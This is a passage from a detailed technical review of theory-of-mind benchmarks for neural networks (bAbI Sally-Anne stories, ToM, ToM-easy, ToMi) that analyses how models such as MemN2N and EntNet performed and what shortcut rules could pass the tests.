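| Belief to action | Anne moves the milk to the fridge. Sally believes it is in the fridge. | Sally believes the milk is in the pantry. She leaves, Anne moves it to the fridge, and Sally returns. | Where did Sally search for the milk? |
| Action to belief | Sally puts the milk in the pantry. Anne moves it to the fridge. | Sally puts the milk in the pantry and leaves. Anne moves it to the fridge, and Sally returns. | Where does Sally believe the milk is? |
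| Action to action | The same as for action to belief | The same as for action to belief | Where did Sally search for the milk? |

The belief-to-action stories state what Sally believes, and the network has to predict what she does. In the action-to-belief stories, the network has to work out her belief from the events. The action-to-action stories require both steps but don't mention the belief that connects them, and their false-belief version is the Sally-Anne test in bAbI form.

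Grant and colleagues used action-to-action stories in both of their tests. Sally is present when the milk moves in every true-belief story and absent in every false-belief story. To succeed, a network had to answer every question in both tests correctly, so it could not pass by always naming the milk's first location.

Grant and colleagues trained MemN2N on each template separately, on the first two together and on all three. For each of the five choices, they used false-belief stories for none, half or all of the training set, which gave 15 training conditions. They also varied the size of the network's vectors, the number of hops, the number of examples (1,000 or 10,000) and the number of people, objects and containers to choose from. They ran every combination ten times.

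There was good reason to vary the share of false beliefs. Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, had compared two models of how a child might predict where Sally will look. In the "copy" model, her belief always matches the world. In the "perspective" model, it matches the world if she could see the toy move, and otherwise it usually stays as it was:

$$P(\text{Sally believes the toy is in its new place}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if she could see the move} \\ \gamma & \text{if she could not} \end{cases}$$

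The number $\gamma$ is the small chance that she found out some other way, perhaps from her sister. Goodman and colleagues simulated a learner that mostly observes people with true beliefs. In each batch of 27 episodes, the copy model predicted 26 correctly. The learner at first favoured the copy model because it was simpler, and switched to the perspective model only after seeing enough exceptions. For a network trained on no false beliefs, the copy model fits every example, so training does not push it to learn anything else.

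### How MemN2N performed

The table summarises the results for MemN2N.

| Training stories | True-belief test | False-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief to action | Failed | Succeeded |
| Action to belief | Did better when all training beliefs were true | Did better when all training beliefs were false |
| Belief to action and action to belief | Failed | Failed |
| Action to action, half with false beliefs | Median about 55 per cent | Median about 55 per cent |
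| Action to action, all with true beliefs | Did well | Did badly |
| Action to action, all with false beliefs | Did badly | Did well |
| All three templates | Failed | Failed |

After training on belief-to-action stories, MemN2N passed the false-belief test, whatever the share of false beliefs in training. Grant and colleagues concluded that it had learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In training, that sentence always stated her belief, so the container was always the right answer. If they had used only this test, the network would have appeared to understand that Sally was mistaken.

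In the test stories, the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container is the one where she puts the milk in the pantry. If she then leaves before Anne moves the milk to the fridge, "pantry" is the correct answer. If she stays and sees Anne move it, the network still answers "pantry", which is wrong.

This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sally never changes her mind in a belief-to-action story. In the true-belief version, the statement of her belief comes after the milk has moved, and in the false-belief version she sees nothing that contradicts her belief. A network that starts with random weights could not learn from these stories that seeing the milk move changes where Sally searches.

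Adding the action-to-belief stories supplied the missing information by showing what Sally believes after she sees, or does not see, the milk move. The belief-to-action stories show that she searches where she believes the milk is. The action-to-belief stories follow the same events as the test stories, so a reader only has to recognise that "Where did Sally search?" has the same answer as "Where does Sally believe the milk is?" MemN2N failed both tests after this training. Grant and colleagues took this as evidence that it could not connect actions to beliefs and beliefs to actions.

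The results for action-to-action training suggest that MemN2N had a more basic difficulty. Here the training and test stories came from the same template, so the network did not have to transfer what it learned from one kind of question to another. When trained on only true or only false beliefs, it did well on the matching test, where a fixed rule such as "name the latest container" or "name the first container" is enough. When it was trained on a mixture, the rule had to depend on whether Sally left, and the median score fell to about 55 per cent on both tests. Guessing between the two containers in each story would score 50 per cent.

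Some runs may have done much better than the median, but the typical run had clearly not learned the distinction. Grant and colleagues concluded that the network was memorising its input instead of reasoning about the world or anyone's beliefs. But after this training, a network could have passed just by memorising how the stories are built, and most runs did not learn to do this.

In the published examples, Sally leaves the room in every false-belief story and no true-belief story. A network could therefore pass both tests without any record of what Sally saw, by naming the first container if the word "exited" appears anywhere in the story and the latest container if it does not. To expose this shortcut, the tests would need stories in which Sally leaves and returns before the milk moves, or in which somebody else leaves.

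### The Multiple Observer model

Grant and colleagues then extended MemN2N so that it had a separate memory for each character, plus one for an "oracle" that observes everything. They called this the Multiple Observer model. For a story with $N$ sentences and $M$ characters, they gave the model a table $S$ with $N$ rows and $M + 1$ columns. The entry $S_{ij}$ is 1 if observer $j$ can observe the event in sentence $i$, and 0 otherwise. The false-belief story about the milk would have this table:

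| Sentence | Oracle | Anne | Sally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally placed the milk in the pantry. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sally exited the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anne moved the milk to the fridge. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sally entered the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model leaves out of each memory the sentences marked 0. Sally's memory therefore contains only one sentence about the milk, which places it in the pantry. The model then performs the usual MemN2N lookup in each memory separately, which gives an output vector $o_\ell$ for each observer $\ell$. A further attention step compares these outputs with the question vector $u$ and gives each observer a weight:

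$$r_\ell = \frac{e^{u \cdot o_\ell}}{\sum_n e^{u \cdot o_n}}$$

The model blends the outputs in these proportions, adds the question vector and computes the answer $\hat{a}$ from the result:

$$\hat{a} = f\left(u + \sum_\ell r_\ell\, o_\ell\right)$$

For example, suppose the inner products are 2 for the oracle, 2 for Anne and 5 for Sally. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4 and $e^5$ about 148.4, Sally's memory gets a weight of 148.4 / 163.2, or 0.91, and the other two get 0.045 each. The answer then comes almost entirely from Sally's version of the story. If the oracle's weight were 1 and the other weights 0, the model would be the same as the original MemN2N.

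The Multiple Observer model scored higher than MemN2N in every training condition. After training on all three templates, it was close to 100 per cent on both tests, so the extra kinds of story no longer lowered accuracy. In the false-belief test, most of its attention went to Sally's memory. In the true-belief test, it gave the three memories similar weights.

The equal weights follow from the equations. When both characters observe everything, all three memories contain the same story and give the same output $o$. The weights add up to one, so the blend is also $o$. The model therefore computes what MemN2N would with the same learned parameters, and the separate memories cannot directly help with a true-belief story. They probably helped by making training easier. MemN2N had to learn when to name the latest container and when an earlier one, but in Sally's own memory the latest container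 is right in both true-belief and false-belief stories.

The attention weights do not show that the model connected the name "Sally" in the question with Sally's memory. The questions were always about the character who might miss the move. In a false-belief story, her memory is the only one that differs from the oracle's, so the model could have learned to favour whichever memory was different. Asking where Anne would search in the same stories would have tested this.

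### What the table of observers supplied

Grant and colleagues acknowledged that a model would normally have to infer from the story who observes what, but they supplied this information so that they could study its effect. In the milk story, the model would otherwise have to notice that Sally has left the kitchen and conclude that she is still away when Anne moves the milk, so she cannot see it happen. This inference, which they made for the model, is the part of the Sally-Anne test that most clearly goes beyond an ordinary bAbI question.

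The table showed that Sally missed the move and also removed the sentence describing it from her memory, so the move could not affect her belief. The question then became little more than "Where is the milk?" for a shorter story, which MemN2N could already answer.

Later work with language models suggests that this second step can be the harder one. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models which characters perceived each event in a later set of Sally-Anne stories. The models were right 78 per cent of the time on average, and most did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories. Even when given the correct list of perceivers, the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs less accurately for the false-belief stories. Their scores improved when a program removed the events that the models judged the character had missed,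 much as the table does for the Multiple Observer model.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares filtering the story in this way with having a language model write out a record of everyone's beliefs, and reports that the better method depends on the model.

A network can also learn for itself what someone can see, at least outside language. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes ToMnet, a network that predicts how simulated agents will move around a grid. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, while the agents could see only part of it. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, objects sometimes swapped places out of an agent's sight, and ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would carry on as if nothing had changed. It had no built-in rule about what agents could see and had to learn this from their past behaviour, which a short written story does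 not provide.

The table of observers also does not record what one character thinks another has seen. In the milk story, a model could estimate what Anne thinks Sally believes by keeping only the sentences that both of them observed. This correctly gives "pantry". But if Sally watched the move through a window without Anne noticing, both would have observed it, and the same method would wrongly give "fridge", since Anne would still expect Sally to look in the pantry.

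The questions in the 2017 stories were only about first-order beliefs. Nematzadeh and colleagues, who included all three of the 2017 researchers, later named this as a limitation. Another was that each story had only one question, with no reality or memory question as a control. A network that answered "pantry" might have tracked Sally's belief, or might have kept no record that the milk was now in the fridge.

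## The ToM and ToM-easy datasets, 2018

Nematzadeh and colleagues built two datasets, ToM and ToM-easy, that added the second-order, reality and memory questions missing from the 2017 stories. Le, Boureau and Nickel named the pair ToM-bAbI in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019). Four memory networks answered every question in ToM-easy correctly, but none passed ToM. Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that the networks could not keep track of conflicting states of the world. However, one of the four answered nearly every belief question correctly and failed only when asked where an object had been at the beginning.

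### Three stories and four questions

In the published examples, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. The three story types differ in who leaves or enters the kitchen before and after the move.

| Event | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne and Sally enter the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge | yes | yes | yes |
| Sally leaves | no | yes | yes |
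| Anne moves the milk to the pantry | yes | yes | yes |
| Anne leaves | no | no | yes |
| Sally comes back | no | no | yes |

In the third type, Sally finds out where the milk is, but Anne has already left and doesn't know that Sally has found out. The ice-cream van test has a similar plot, in which Mary hears about the van's new location without John knowing.

Four questions for each type of story make twelve combinations, with these answers:

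| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The memory and reality answers do not depend on the type of story, so a network can get them right without tracking who was in the room. The answers to the belief questions depend on the story type, but each question has the same answer in two of the three types. A network that got the memory and reality questions right and always answered "pantry" to the first-order question and "fridge" to the second-order one would be correct on ten of the twelve combinations of story type and question. If all combinations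 were equally common, it would score 83 per cent without inferring what anyone had seen.

### What a character learns on entering a room

In the third type of story, no sentence describes Sally finding the milk when she comes back. Nematzadeh and colleagues assumed that all containers are transparent, so anyone who enters a room learns where the objects in it are. In terms of the belief records, the rule is

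$$B_a \leftarrow W \quad \text{if } a \text{ enters the room where the milk is}$$

Anne's record of what Sally believes changes in the same way, but only if Anne sees Sally come in. For the third type of story, this gives:

| Event | $W$ | $B_{\text{Sally}}$ | $B_{\text{Anne}}$ | $B_{\text{Anne, Sally}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are in the kitchen with the milk | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
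| Sally leaves | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Anne moves the milk | pantry | fridge | pantry | fridge |
| Anne leaves | pantry | fridge | pantry | fridge |
| Sally comes back | pantry | pantry | pantry | fridge |

In the 2017 false-belief stories of Grant and colleagues, Sally returns to the kitchen but still searches where she left the milk. Under the 2018 convention, she would search where Anne has put it. A network that had learned one dataset perfectly would therefore get this kind of story wrong in the other, but the error would not mean that it had failed to track her belief.

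The original puppet play matches the 2017 stories, since Sally still looks in her basket after she comes back. Under the 2018 convention, coming back would correct her belief, so she stays away in the 2018 false-belief stories.

Nematzadeh and colleagues chose transparent containers to keep the three types of story as similar as possible. With opaque containers, they might have needed a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry" to show that she had found the milk, and a network could have learned to give a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared. However, the sentences in which characters leave the room still differ between the three types, and a network can use them in the same way.

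Transparent containers also make the first-order question slightly odd. In a false-belief story, Sally would have to enter the kitchen to look in the fridge, and would then see the milk in the pantry. The answer "fridge" is therefore correct only as the place she has in mind before she enters.

Later researchers described the convention differently even for a single dataset, ToMi, the 2019 successor to ToM. In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) write that a character who re-enters the room knows where the object is now. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* instead describes ToMi's containers as opaque, so only characters who were present for the move know the new location. But that paper's belief-tracking program gives a character who enters a room everything it has recorded about that room, including what is in the containers.

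### One episode or several

Each ToM-easy story is a single episode of one of the three types. A ToM training story joins five randomly chosen episodes, and a ToM test story joins four and ends with a single question. Nematzadeh and colleagues put the test question at the end because questions near the beginning are easier. Early in a story, the text has mentioned fewer containers that a network could confuse with the answer. An episode has four, five or seven sentences, so a ToM test story has between 16 and 28 sentences.

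The extra episodes make the memory question in particular harder. In ToM-easy, the object's first location is only a few sentences back, but in ToM the answer is its first location in the whole story, which may be in an earlier episode if the object has already appeared.

Nematzadeh and colleagues tested MemN2N, EntNet, the Relation Network and the Multiple Observer model, which is MemN2N with a separate memory for each character. They trained each network on all the story types together, using 10,000 training examples per dataset. To pass, a network had to score above 95 per cent on every combination of story and question.

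### The average scores

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the best networks of each design. For the columns marked "with noise", the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the test stories.

| Model | ToM-easy | ToM-easy with noise | ToM | ToM with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemN2N | 100 | 90.3 | 82.4 | 77.0 |
| Multiple Observer | 100 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
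| EntNet | 100 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 |
| Relation Network | 100 | 87.8 | 94.3 | 76.8 |

MemN2N scored 82.4 per cent on ToM, about what a network would score if it ignored the type of story. On ToM-easy, its best run scored 100 per cent. Its median over all runs was close to 100 per cent on the memory, reality and second-order questions, but about 50 per cent on the first-order question in both kinds of false-belief story. Scores for EntNet and the Relation Network varied much less between runs.

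The median run of the Multiple Observer model answered the first-order question almost perfectly in second-order false-belief stories but poorly in false-belief stories. The room-entry convention may be partly responsible. Under this convention, Sally is supposed to know that the milk is in the pantry once she returns to the kitchen, but the model has left the sentence about the move out of her memory.

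Sally's memory therefore gives "fridge" in both kinds of false-belief story and "pantry" in the true-belief story, which happen to be the right answers to the second-order question. For the first-order question, the model has to use Sally's memory in false-belief stories and someone else's memory in stories where she comes back. In the 2017 stories, Sally's memory was always enough.

### Which questions the networks failed in ToM

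All four networks passed the reality question. Nematzadeh and colleagues point out that in a true-belief story this question is very similar to bAbI task 1, because one sentence contains the answer. The next table shows the remaining ToM scores. Each cell gives the percentages for true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories, in that order, and "pass" means a score above 95.

| Model | Memory | First-order | Second-order |
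|---|---|---|---|
| MemN2N | 94.4 / 94.3 / 92.8 | 78.2 / 17.3 / 56.4 | 42.9 / pass / pass |
| Multiple Observer | 93.2 / 90.5 / 93.0 | pass / 56.4 / 90.3 | pass / 92.5 / 90.3 |
| EntNet | 74.0 / 76.1 / 74.3 | pass / pass / pass | pass / pass / pass |
| Relation Network | 39.7 / 78.5 / 34.9 | 71.4 / pass / 81.8 | pass / pass / pass |

MemN2N did worst on the two combinations of story and question where the correct answer differs from the usual one. The correct answer to the first-order question is the milk's latest location except in false-belief stories, where MemN2N scored 17.3 per cent. The correct answer to the second-order question is the earlier location except in true-belief stories, where it scored 42.9 per cent. It seems to have learned the usual answer to each question better than the exceptions.

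EntNet failed only the memory questions. If its other nine scores had all been 100 per cent, its average would have been

$$\frac{74.0 + 76.1 + 74.25 + 9 \times 100}{12} = 93.7$$

This matches the average that Nematzadeh and colleagues report, so EntNet must have answered practically every belief question correctly. Nematzadeh and colleagues are right that EntNet failed the dataset as a whole, and their conclusion about conflicting states of the world covers the past as well as beliefs. But Le and colleagues summarise the result as a failure of all the networks on theory-of-mind tasks, which EntNet's scores do not support. The scores do not show that EntNet tracked beliefs either, because Le and colleagues found that a few simple rules could answer every question in both datasets.

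EntNet's trouble with the memory question was predictable, because it updates its record of each object as it reads, so a new location tends to replace the old one. It had passed bAbI task 3, which also asks about an earlier location, but a ToM story may require it to keep the first location through several episodes. Its memory scores were almost the same for all three types of final episode, which would make sense if most of the errors came from events in earlier episodes.

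The Relation Network's reported average of 94.3 per cent is inconsistent with the breakdown of its scores by combination. Even if it had answered all seven of the combinations it passed perfectly, its average would be 84 per cent. This matters only if one relies on the breakdown, because Le and colleagues trained the network again and got an average of 94.4 per cent.

Their new results for MemN2N were quite different from the earlier ones. It averaged 90.7 per cent on ToM instead of 82.4, and the pattern of errors was close to the reverse:

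| Question | MemN2N on ToM, retrained by Le and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Memory | 71.9 |
| Reality | 100 |
| First-order | 98.6 |
| Second-order | 95.3 |

Le and colleagues asked the original researchers about the difference but found no clear reason for it. They suggested that their own tuning of the networks might have been more thorough. Either way, MemN2N's design could score higher on first-order questions than it did in 2018.

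They attributed most of the remaining errors to the length of ToM stories, which could leave the object's first location outside the network's memory. The 50-sentence memory that Nematzadeh and colleagues used would have held every sentence, because even five episodes of seven sentences come to only 35. MemN2N may therefore have had a shorter memory in the new experiment, which would help explain both its worse memory scores and its better belief scores.

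The Relation Network could have had a similar problem. In their original bAbI setup, Santoro and colleagues gave it at most the last 20 sentences before the question, while the average ToM test story has about 21.

### Shortening the memory

Nematzadeh and colleagues had already found that a shorter memory could raise scores. When they cut MemN2N's memory from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on the first-order question in false-belief stories rose from 5.1 to 97.5 per cent. Its accuracy on the easiest combination, the reality question in second-order false-belief stories, rose from 98.3 to 100 per cent.

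The 5.1 per cent conflicts with the paper's table of failed questions, which gives 17.3 per cent for the same combination. Perhaps the two figures come from different trained networks. The improvement is at least 80 percentage points from either starting point. Both figures are far below the 50 per cent that guessing between the milk's two locations would give, so the network must have named a wrong container most of the time, probably the one where the milk was now.

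A ten-sentence memory always has room for the final episode, which has at most seven sentences, and never holds more than two complete episodes. This makes ToM similar to ToM-easy, which is why Nematzadeh and colleagues called the improvement artificial. They kept the 50-sentence memory for their main results because the memory question may depend on the start of the story.

With the longer memory, MemN2N had to identify which sentences belonged to the current episode as well as infer what Sally believed. For example, it had to learn to ignore a character leaving the room in an earlier episode, which was irrelevant to the final question. With most of the earlier episodes removed, the same design answered the hardest belief question almost perfectly. MemN2N therefore failed on ToM largely because it did not ignore irrelevant episodes, an ability that bAbI stories with many distracting sentences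 also test.

### Adding irrelevant sentences

Nematzadeh and colleagues also tested the networks on stories with added noise, which Le and colleagues describe as the sentence "Phone rang." The noise had a 10 per cent chance of appearing before each sentence of a test story, and it never appeared in the training stories.

Every network's score fell. The Relation Network lost the most, dropping from first place on ToM to last, and the Multiple Observer model lost the least. On ToM-easy the falls look small, but many of the test stories had no interruption at all. A story of $n$ sentences has at least one with probability

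$$1 - 0.9^n$$

Noise interrupts 34 per cent of true-belief stories, 41 per cent of false-belief stories and 52 per cent of the longest type, or about 43 per cent on average. Since the networks made no errors on ToM-easy without noise, their errors with noise presumably all came from the interrupted stories. If so, the Relation Network got about 29 per cent of these stories wrong, and the Multiple Observer model about 10 per cent.

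The networks may have relied on the position or number of sentences. Without noise, every true-belief story in ToM-easy has four sentences and every false-belief story has five. One noise sentence about a phone ringing brings a true-belief story to five. A network that identified the type by length would then answer as if the story were a false-belief one, even though Sally had watched the milk move.

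The test shows only that what the networks had learned was easy to disrupt. Nematzadeh and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that none of the networks could use the meaning of the sentences. But the networks had never seen irrelevant sentences of this kind in training, so they had no chance to learn to ignore them. Including such sentences in the training data would have shown whether they could learn to do so.

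### How MemN2N told the stories apart

Children learn to answer first-order questions before second-order ones, but MemN2N did better on the second-order ones. To find out why, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues examined which sentences the network attended to (*Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, 2018). They trained it on ToM without noise and tested it with noise, then averaged the attention weights of the best three-hop network over all the stories of each type.

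For second-order questions, the network's attention weights differed between types of story, and it attended to sentences about people moving, such as the one in which Sally leaves. For first-order questions, the weights were much the same for every type of story, even though the correct answer differed between types.

Burns and colleagues explained this by treating each belief question as a sorting problem. To answer the second-order question, a network only has to separate true-belief stories from the other two types. It can do this by checking for the word "exited", which appears in both kinds of false-belief story and never in a true-belief one. It can answer "fridge" if someone exits and "pantry" otherwise, without tracking what Anne knows about Sally. In ToM it also has to check that the exit belongs to the current episode.

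The first-order question has different answers in the two kinds of false-belief story, so the presence of "exited" is not enough. The number of exits in an episode shows the difficulty:

| Exits in the episode | Type of story | First-order answer | Second-order answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True belief | pantry | pantry |
| 1 | False belief | fridge | fridge |
| 2 | Second-order false belief | pantry | fridge |

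A single threshold between zero and one exit gives the right answer to the second-order question. No single threshold works for the first-order question, because the answer changes to "fridge" and then back again, as in the XOR problem. This pattern is harder to learn than the presence of one word, but a network can still learn to answer the question, for example by checking whether anyone enters after the milk has moved. MemN2N's best runs answered these questions correctly in ToM-easy.

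Burns and colleagues and Nematzadeh and colleagues each tested the explanation by training MemN2N on deliberately wrong first-order answers. They changed the answers in different ways:

| First-order answers | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Changed by Nematzadeh and colleagues | pantry | fridge | fridge |
| Changed by Burns and colleagues | pantry | pantry | pantry |

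MemN2N did well with both changes. In the version used by Burns and colleagues, it answered all the first-order questions as the altered data required. But their change made the milk's latest location the correct answer in every story, so the network no longer had to distinguish any types. Its success is consistent with their explanation, but any network that could answer the reality question should have succeeded too.

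Nematzadeh and colleagues made a better test by giving the first-order question the same pattern of answers as the second-order one, so the network still had to separate true-belief stories from the rest. Median accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for every combination. MemN2N could therefore learn from stories in which Sally stands in front of the milk but still looks for it in the wrong place, and it learned these false answers more easily than the true ones.

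## The ToMi dataset and the rules that passed without tracking beliefs, 2019

In 2019, Le and colleagues published rules that answer every question in ToM and ToM-easy without using any information about which character did what, so the rules would work just as well with every character's name blanked out. The researchers also published ToMi, a dataset on which the same rules fail on most of the stories. They took "reasoning about another agent" as a working definition of theory of mind, and argued that a test of it should at least be impossible to pass without information about the other agent, a condition that ToM and ToM-easy do not meet.

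### Four rules for four questions

A program that follows the rules starts by looking for a keyword in the question.

- If the question contains "beginning" (the memory question), the answer is the object's first location in the story.
- If it contains "really" (the reality question), the answer is the object's latest location.
- If it contains "look" (the first-order question), the program checks for the word "exited" after the sentence that says what the object "is in". If it finds one, the answer is the object's latest location before the last exit. Otherwise, the answer is its latest location in the story.
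- If it contains "think" (the second-order question), the program does the same, but uses the first exit instead of the last.

For the three example stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, in which Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry, the rules give these answers:

| | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits after "The milk is in the fridge" | none | Sally | Sally, then Anne |
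| Memory | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look? | pantry (no exit) | fridge (before Sally's exit) | pantry (before Anne's exit) |
| Second-order: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry (no exit) | fridge (before Sally's exit) | fridge (before Sally's exit) |

All twelve answers are correct, but the first-order answer in the last column is correct for the wrong reason. Sally will look in the pantry because she came back and saw the milk there. The rules give "pantry" because Anne left after moving the milk. If Sally had stayed away, the rules would still give "pantry", which would be wrong, but neither dataset contains such a story.

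The rules also work on the longer ToM stories. The sentence saying what the milk "is in" marks the start of the latest episode, so exits in earlier episodes don't count. The added sentence "Phone rang." doesn't affect the rules, because they don't use line numbers. A program following them would have done better on the 2018 noise test than any of the four networks.

Le and colleagues compare this problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's reactions. They note that all the networks they tested could learn such rules, so high scores on ToM were not surprising, though this does not prove that the networks did learn them.

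### How ToMi generates a story

Nematzadeh and colleagues had used a separate generator for each type of story, which is why the word "exited" never appeared in a true-belief story. Le and colleagues replaced these with one random generator. It chooses two rooms, two main characters, an object and two containers. Each story begins by placing both characters in the same room and stating which container the object is in. In half of the stories, one character (Anne, say) then moves the object and the other (Sally) leaves, in random order. The other half have three events, also in random order: the object's move and two changes of place by the characters.

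The generator keeps track of everyone's beliefs as it goes and only finds out at the end which type of story it has written. It keeps the story if it still needs one of that type and discards it otherwise. Second-order false beliefs are rare. The story must be one of the longer ones, the move must come between the two changes of place, Anne must then leave, and Sally must return to the original room instead of entering the other one. The probability of this is

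$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{24}$$

so the generator has to write about 24 stories for each one of this type.

Sally leaves at some point in every ToMi story, so the word "exited" no longer identifies the story type. The order of events matters instead, because she knows where the object is if she leaves after it is moved but may not if she leaves before. The word "entered" later in the story doesn't show that she has come back either, since she may have entered the other room.

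The generator then adds distractions. A third character may enter one of the rooms and may leave again, so an exit can be irrelevant to both main characters. The generator also inserts up to two sentences in which someone likes, loves, dislikes or hates an object or a container. These sentences shift the line numbers and change how often the story mentions each thing, so a network cannot rely on line numbers or mention counts.

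The last two repairs are to the questions. In ToM, the first-order question was always about the character who might miss the move, so a network could ignore the name in it. ToMi asks about both main characters. It also asks all six questions about every story: where the object is, where it was in the beginning, where each character will look for it, and where each thinks the other will look. The earlier datasets generated a separate story for each type of question, so nobody could check whether a network that answered a false-belief question correctly would also give the object's real location in the same story.

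One of Le and colleagues' sample stories shows how these changes defeat the rules. Carter and Abigail are on the porch, and the potato is in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves the porch and enters the hall. Carter then moves the potato to a green envelope. A third character, Oliver, dislikes the kitchen and later enters the hall.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the potato at the beginning? | suitcase | suitcase |
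| Where is the potato really? | envelope | envelope |
| Where will Abigail look for it? | suitcase | suitcase |
| Where will Carter look for it? | envelope | suitcase |
| Where does Carter think Abigail will look? | suitcase | suitcase |
| Where does Abigail think Carter will look? | suitcase | suitcase |

The rules give the same answer for Carter as for Abigail, although Carter moved the potato himself. This is still an ordinary false-belief story, and asking about the second character is enough to expose the mistake. (The correct answers here follow from the story. Arodi and Cheung later found that ToMi's own labels were wrong for some second-order questions like the last one.)

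### Joint accuracy

The rules answer five of the six questions about the potato correctly, which is 83 per cent. Le and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, joint accuracy, under which a story counts only if every answer is right:

$$\text{Acc}_J(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$$

$S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, and $\mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$ is 1 if the model's answer $\hat{a}_q$ matches the correct answer $a_q$ and 0 otherwise. The product of these values for a story is 1 only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so the potato story adds nothing to the rules' joint accuracy.

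A model that guessed between two containers would answer all six questions correctly in only $0.5^6$, or 1.6 per cent, of stories. EntNet answered 90.6 per cent of the ToMi questions correctly, but if its errors had been independent, it would have got all six right in only $0.906^6$, or about 55 per cent, of stories. The table compares such estimates with the actual results, in per cent.

| Model | Average accuracy | Joint accuracy if errors were independent | Actual joint accuracy |
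|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 77.5 | 22 | 36.5 |
| MemN2N | 77.2 | 21 | 44.3 |
| Relation Network | 86.0 | 40 | 57.4 |
| EntNet | 90.6 | 55 | 66.8 |

All the actual figures are higher than the estimates, so the errors must have been concentrated in some stories. If EntNet had made the same number of errors but no more than one per story, its joint accuracy would have been only 44 per cent.

### The results on false beliefs

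The rules scored 100 per cent on the earlier datasets but 77.5 per cent on ToMi. The networks' average scores also fell, but the breakdown by question type is more informative. In this table, a question involves a false belief if the correct answer differs from the object's actual location.

| Question | MemN2N | Relation Network | EntNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Reality | 93.4 | 100 | 100 |
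| First-order, no false belief | 85.5 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| First-order, false belief | 12.6 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| Second-order, no false belief | 82.7 | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| Second-order, false belief | 17.3 | 17.8 | 36.6 |

MemN2N and the Relation Network did far worse on questions about false beliefs than they would have by guessing between the two containers. They must have been systematically choosing the wrong container, most likely the one that held the object at the end of the story. Most three-year-olds make the same mistake in the Sally-Anne test.

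This habit fit the training data well. MemN2N scored 70.7 per cent on all first-order questions together, which is consistent with its scores in the table only if about 20 per cent of those questions involved a false belief. Always naming the object's latest location would therefore have scored about 80 per cent on first-order questions and, by the same calculation, about 72 per cent on second-order questions. A model that did this, but gave the first location whenever the question contained "beginning", would average about 84 per cent over all six questions. That is better than MemN2N or Le and colleagues' own rules, and close to the Relation Network's 86 per cent. ToMi balances the types of story, but the answers to most of its questions still match reality, so the average score is weak evidence of how well a model handles false beliefs.

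Joint accuracy is harder to inflate in this way. The character who moved the object always knows where it is, so at most one of the two main characters can be mistaken about it. If 20 per cent of the first-order questions involve a false belief, about 40 per cent of the stories must contain one mistaken character. A model that does not use the names gives the same answer for both characters, so it fails all of those stories and its joint accuracy cannot exceed about 60 per cent. The rules, MemN2N and the Relation Network all scored below this limit. EntNet scored 66.8 per cent, so it must have given different answers for the two characters in at least some stories.

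Le and colleagues concluded that all the networks had failed, but that EntNet's method of tracking the state of the world was useful for theory-of-mind questions. The reason is unclear, since a perfect record of the world state gives the wrong answer to a false-belief question. Perhaps a memory slot for Abigail sometimes kept the potato's location from when she left. EntNet's exact scores are also uncertain. Its figures in the breakdown imply an average of about 86 per cent, not 90.6, so the two sets of results may come from different training runs.

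### Rules that keep track of the characters

Le and colleagues concede in a footnote that a more elaborate set of rules could solve ToMi, but add that it would have to take the agents into account. Arodi and Cheung built something close to this in 2021. Their network, based on EntNet, saves a copy of its memory after every sentence, and a hand-written rule chooses which copy to use for the answer. For a first-order question, the rule picks the copy from the moment the character left the room for good, or from the end of the story if the character stayed or came back. For a second-order question, it finds this time for both characters and uses the earlier one.

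On a corrected version of ToMi, the method raised accuracy on first-order false-belief questions from EntNet's 68 per cent to 94. But its rule for second-order questions is only an approximation. In the second-order false-belief story about the milk, the rule would go back to Anne's exit, when the milk was already in the pantry, and answer that Anne expects Sally to look there, although Anne never saw Sally come back. The method still scored 95 per cent on second-order false-belief questions, so this error can have affected only a few of them.

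Arodi and Cheung also trained a version to work out for itself where each character was. It scored 98 per cent on first-order false-belief questions. They then gave it a story in which Ella enters the hallway and, before the story had mentioned any spinach, asked where the spinach was, using the wording normally used for characters. It answered "hallway". The network had apparently learned to associate that wording with Ella, which ToMi's questions would never have revealed.

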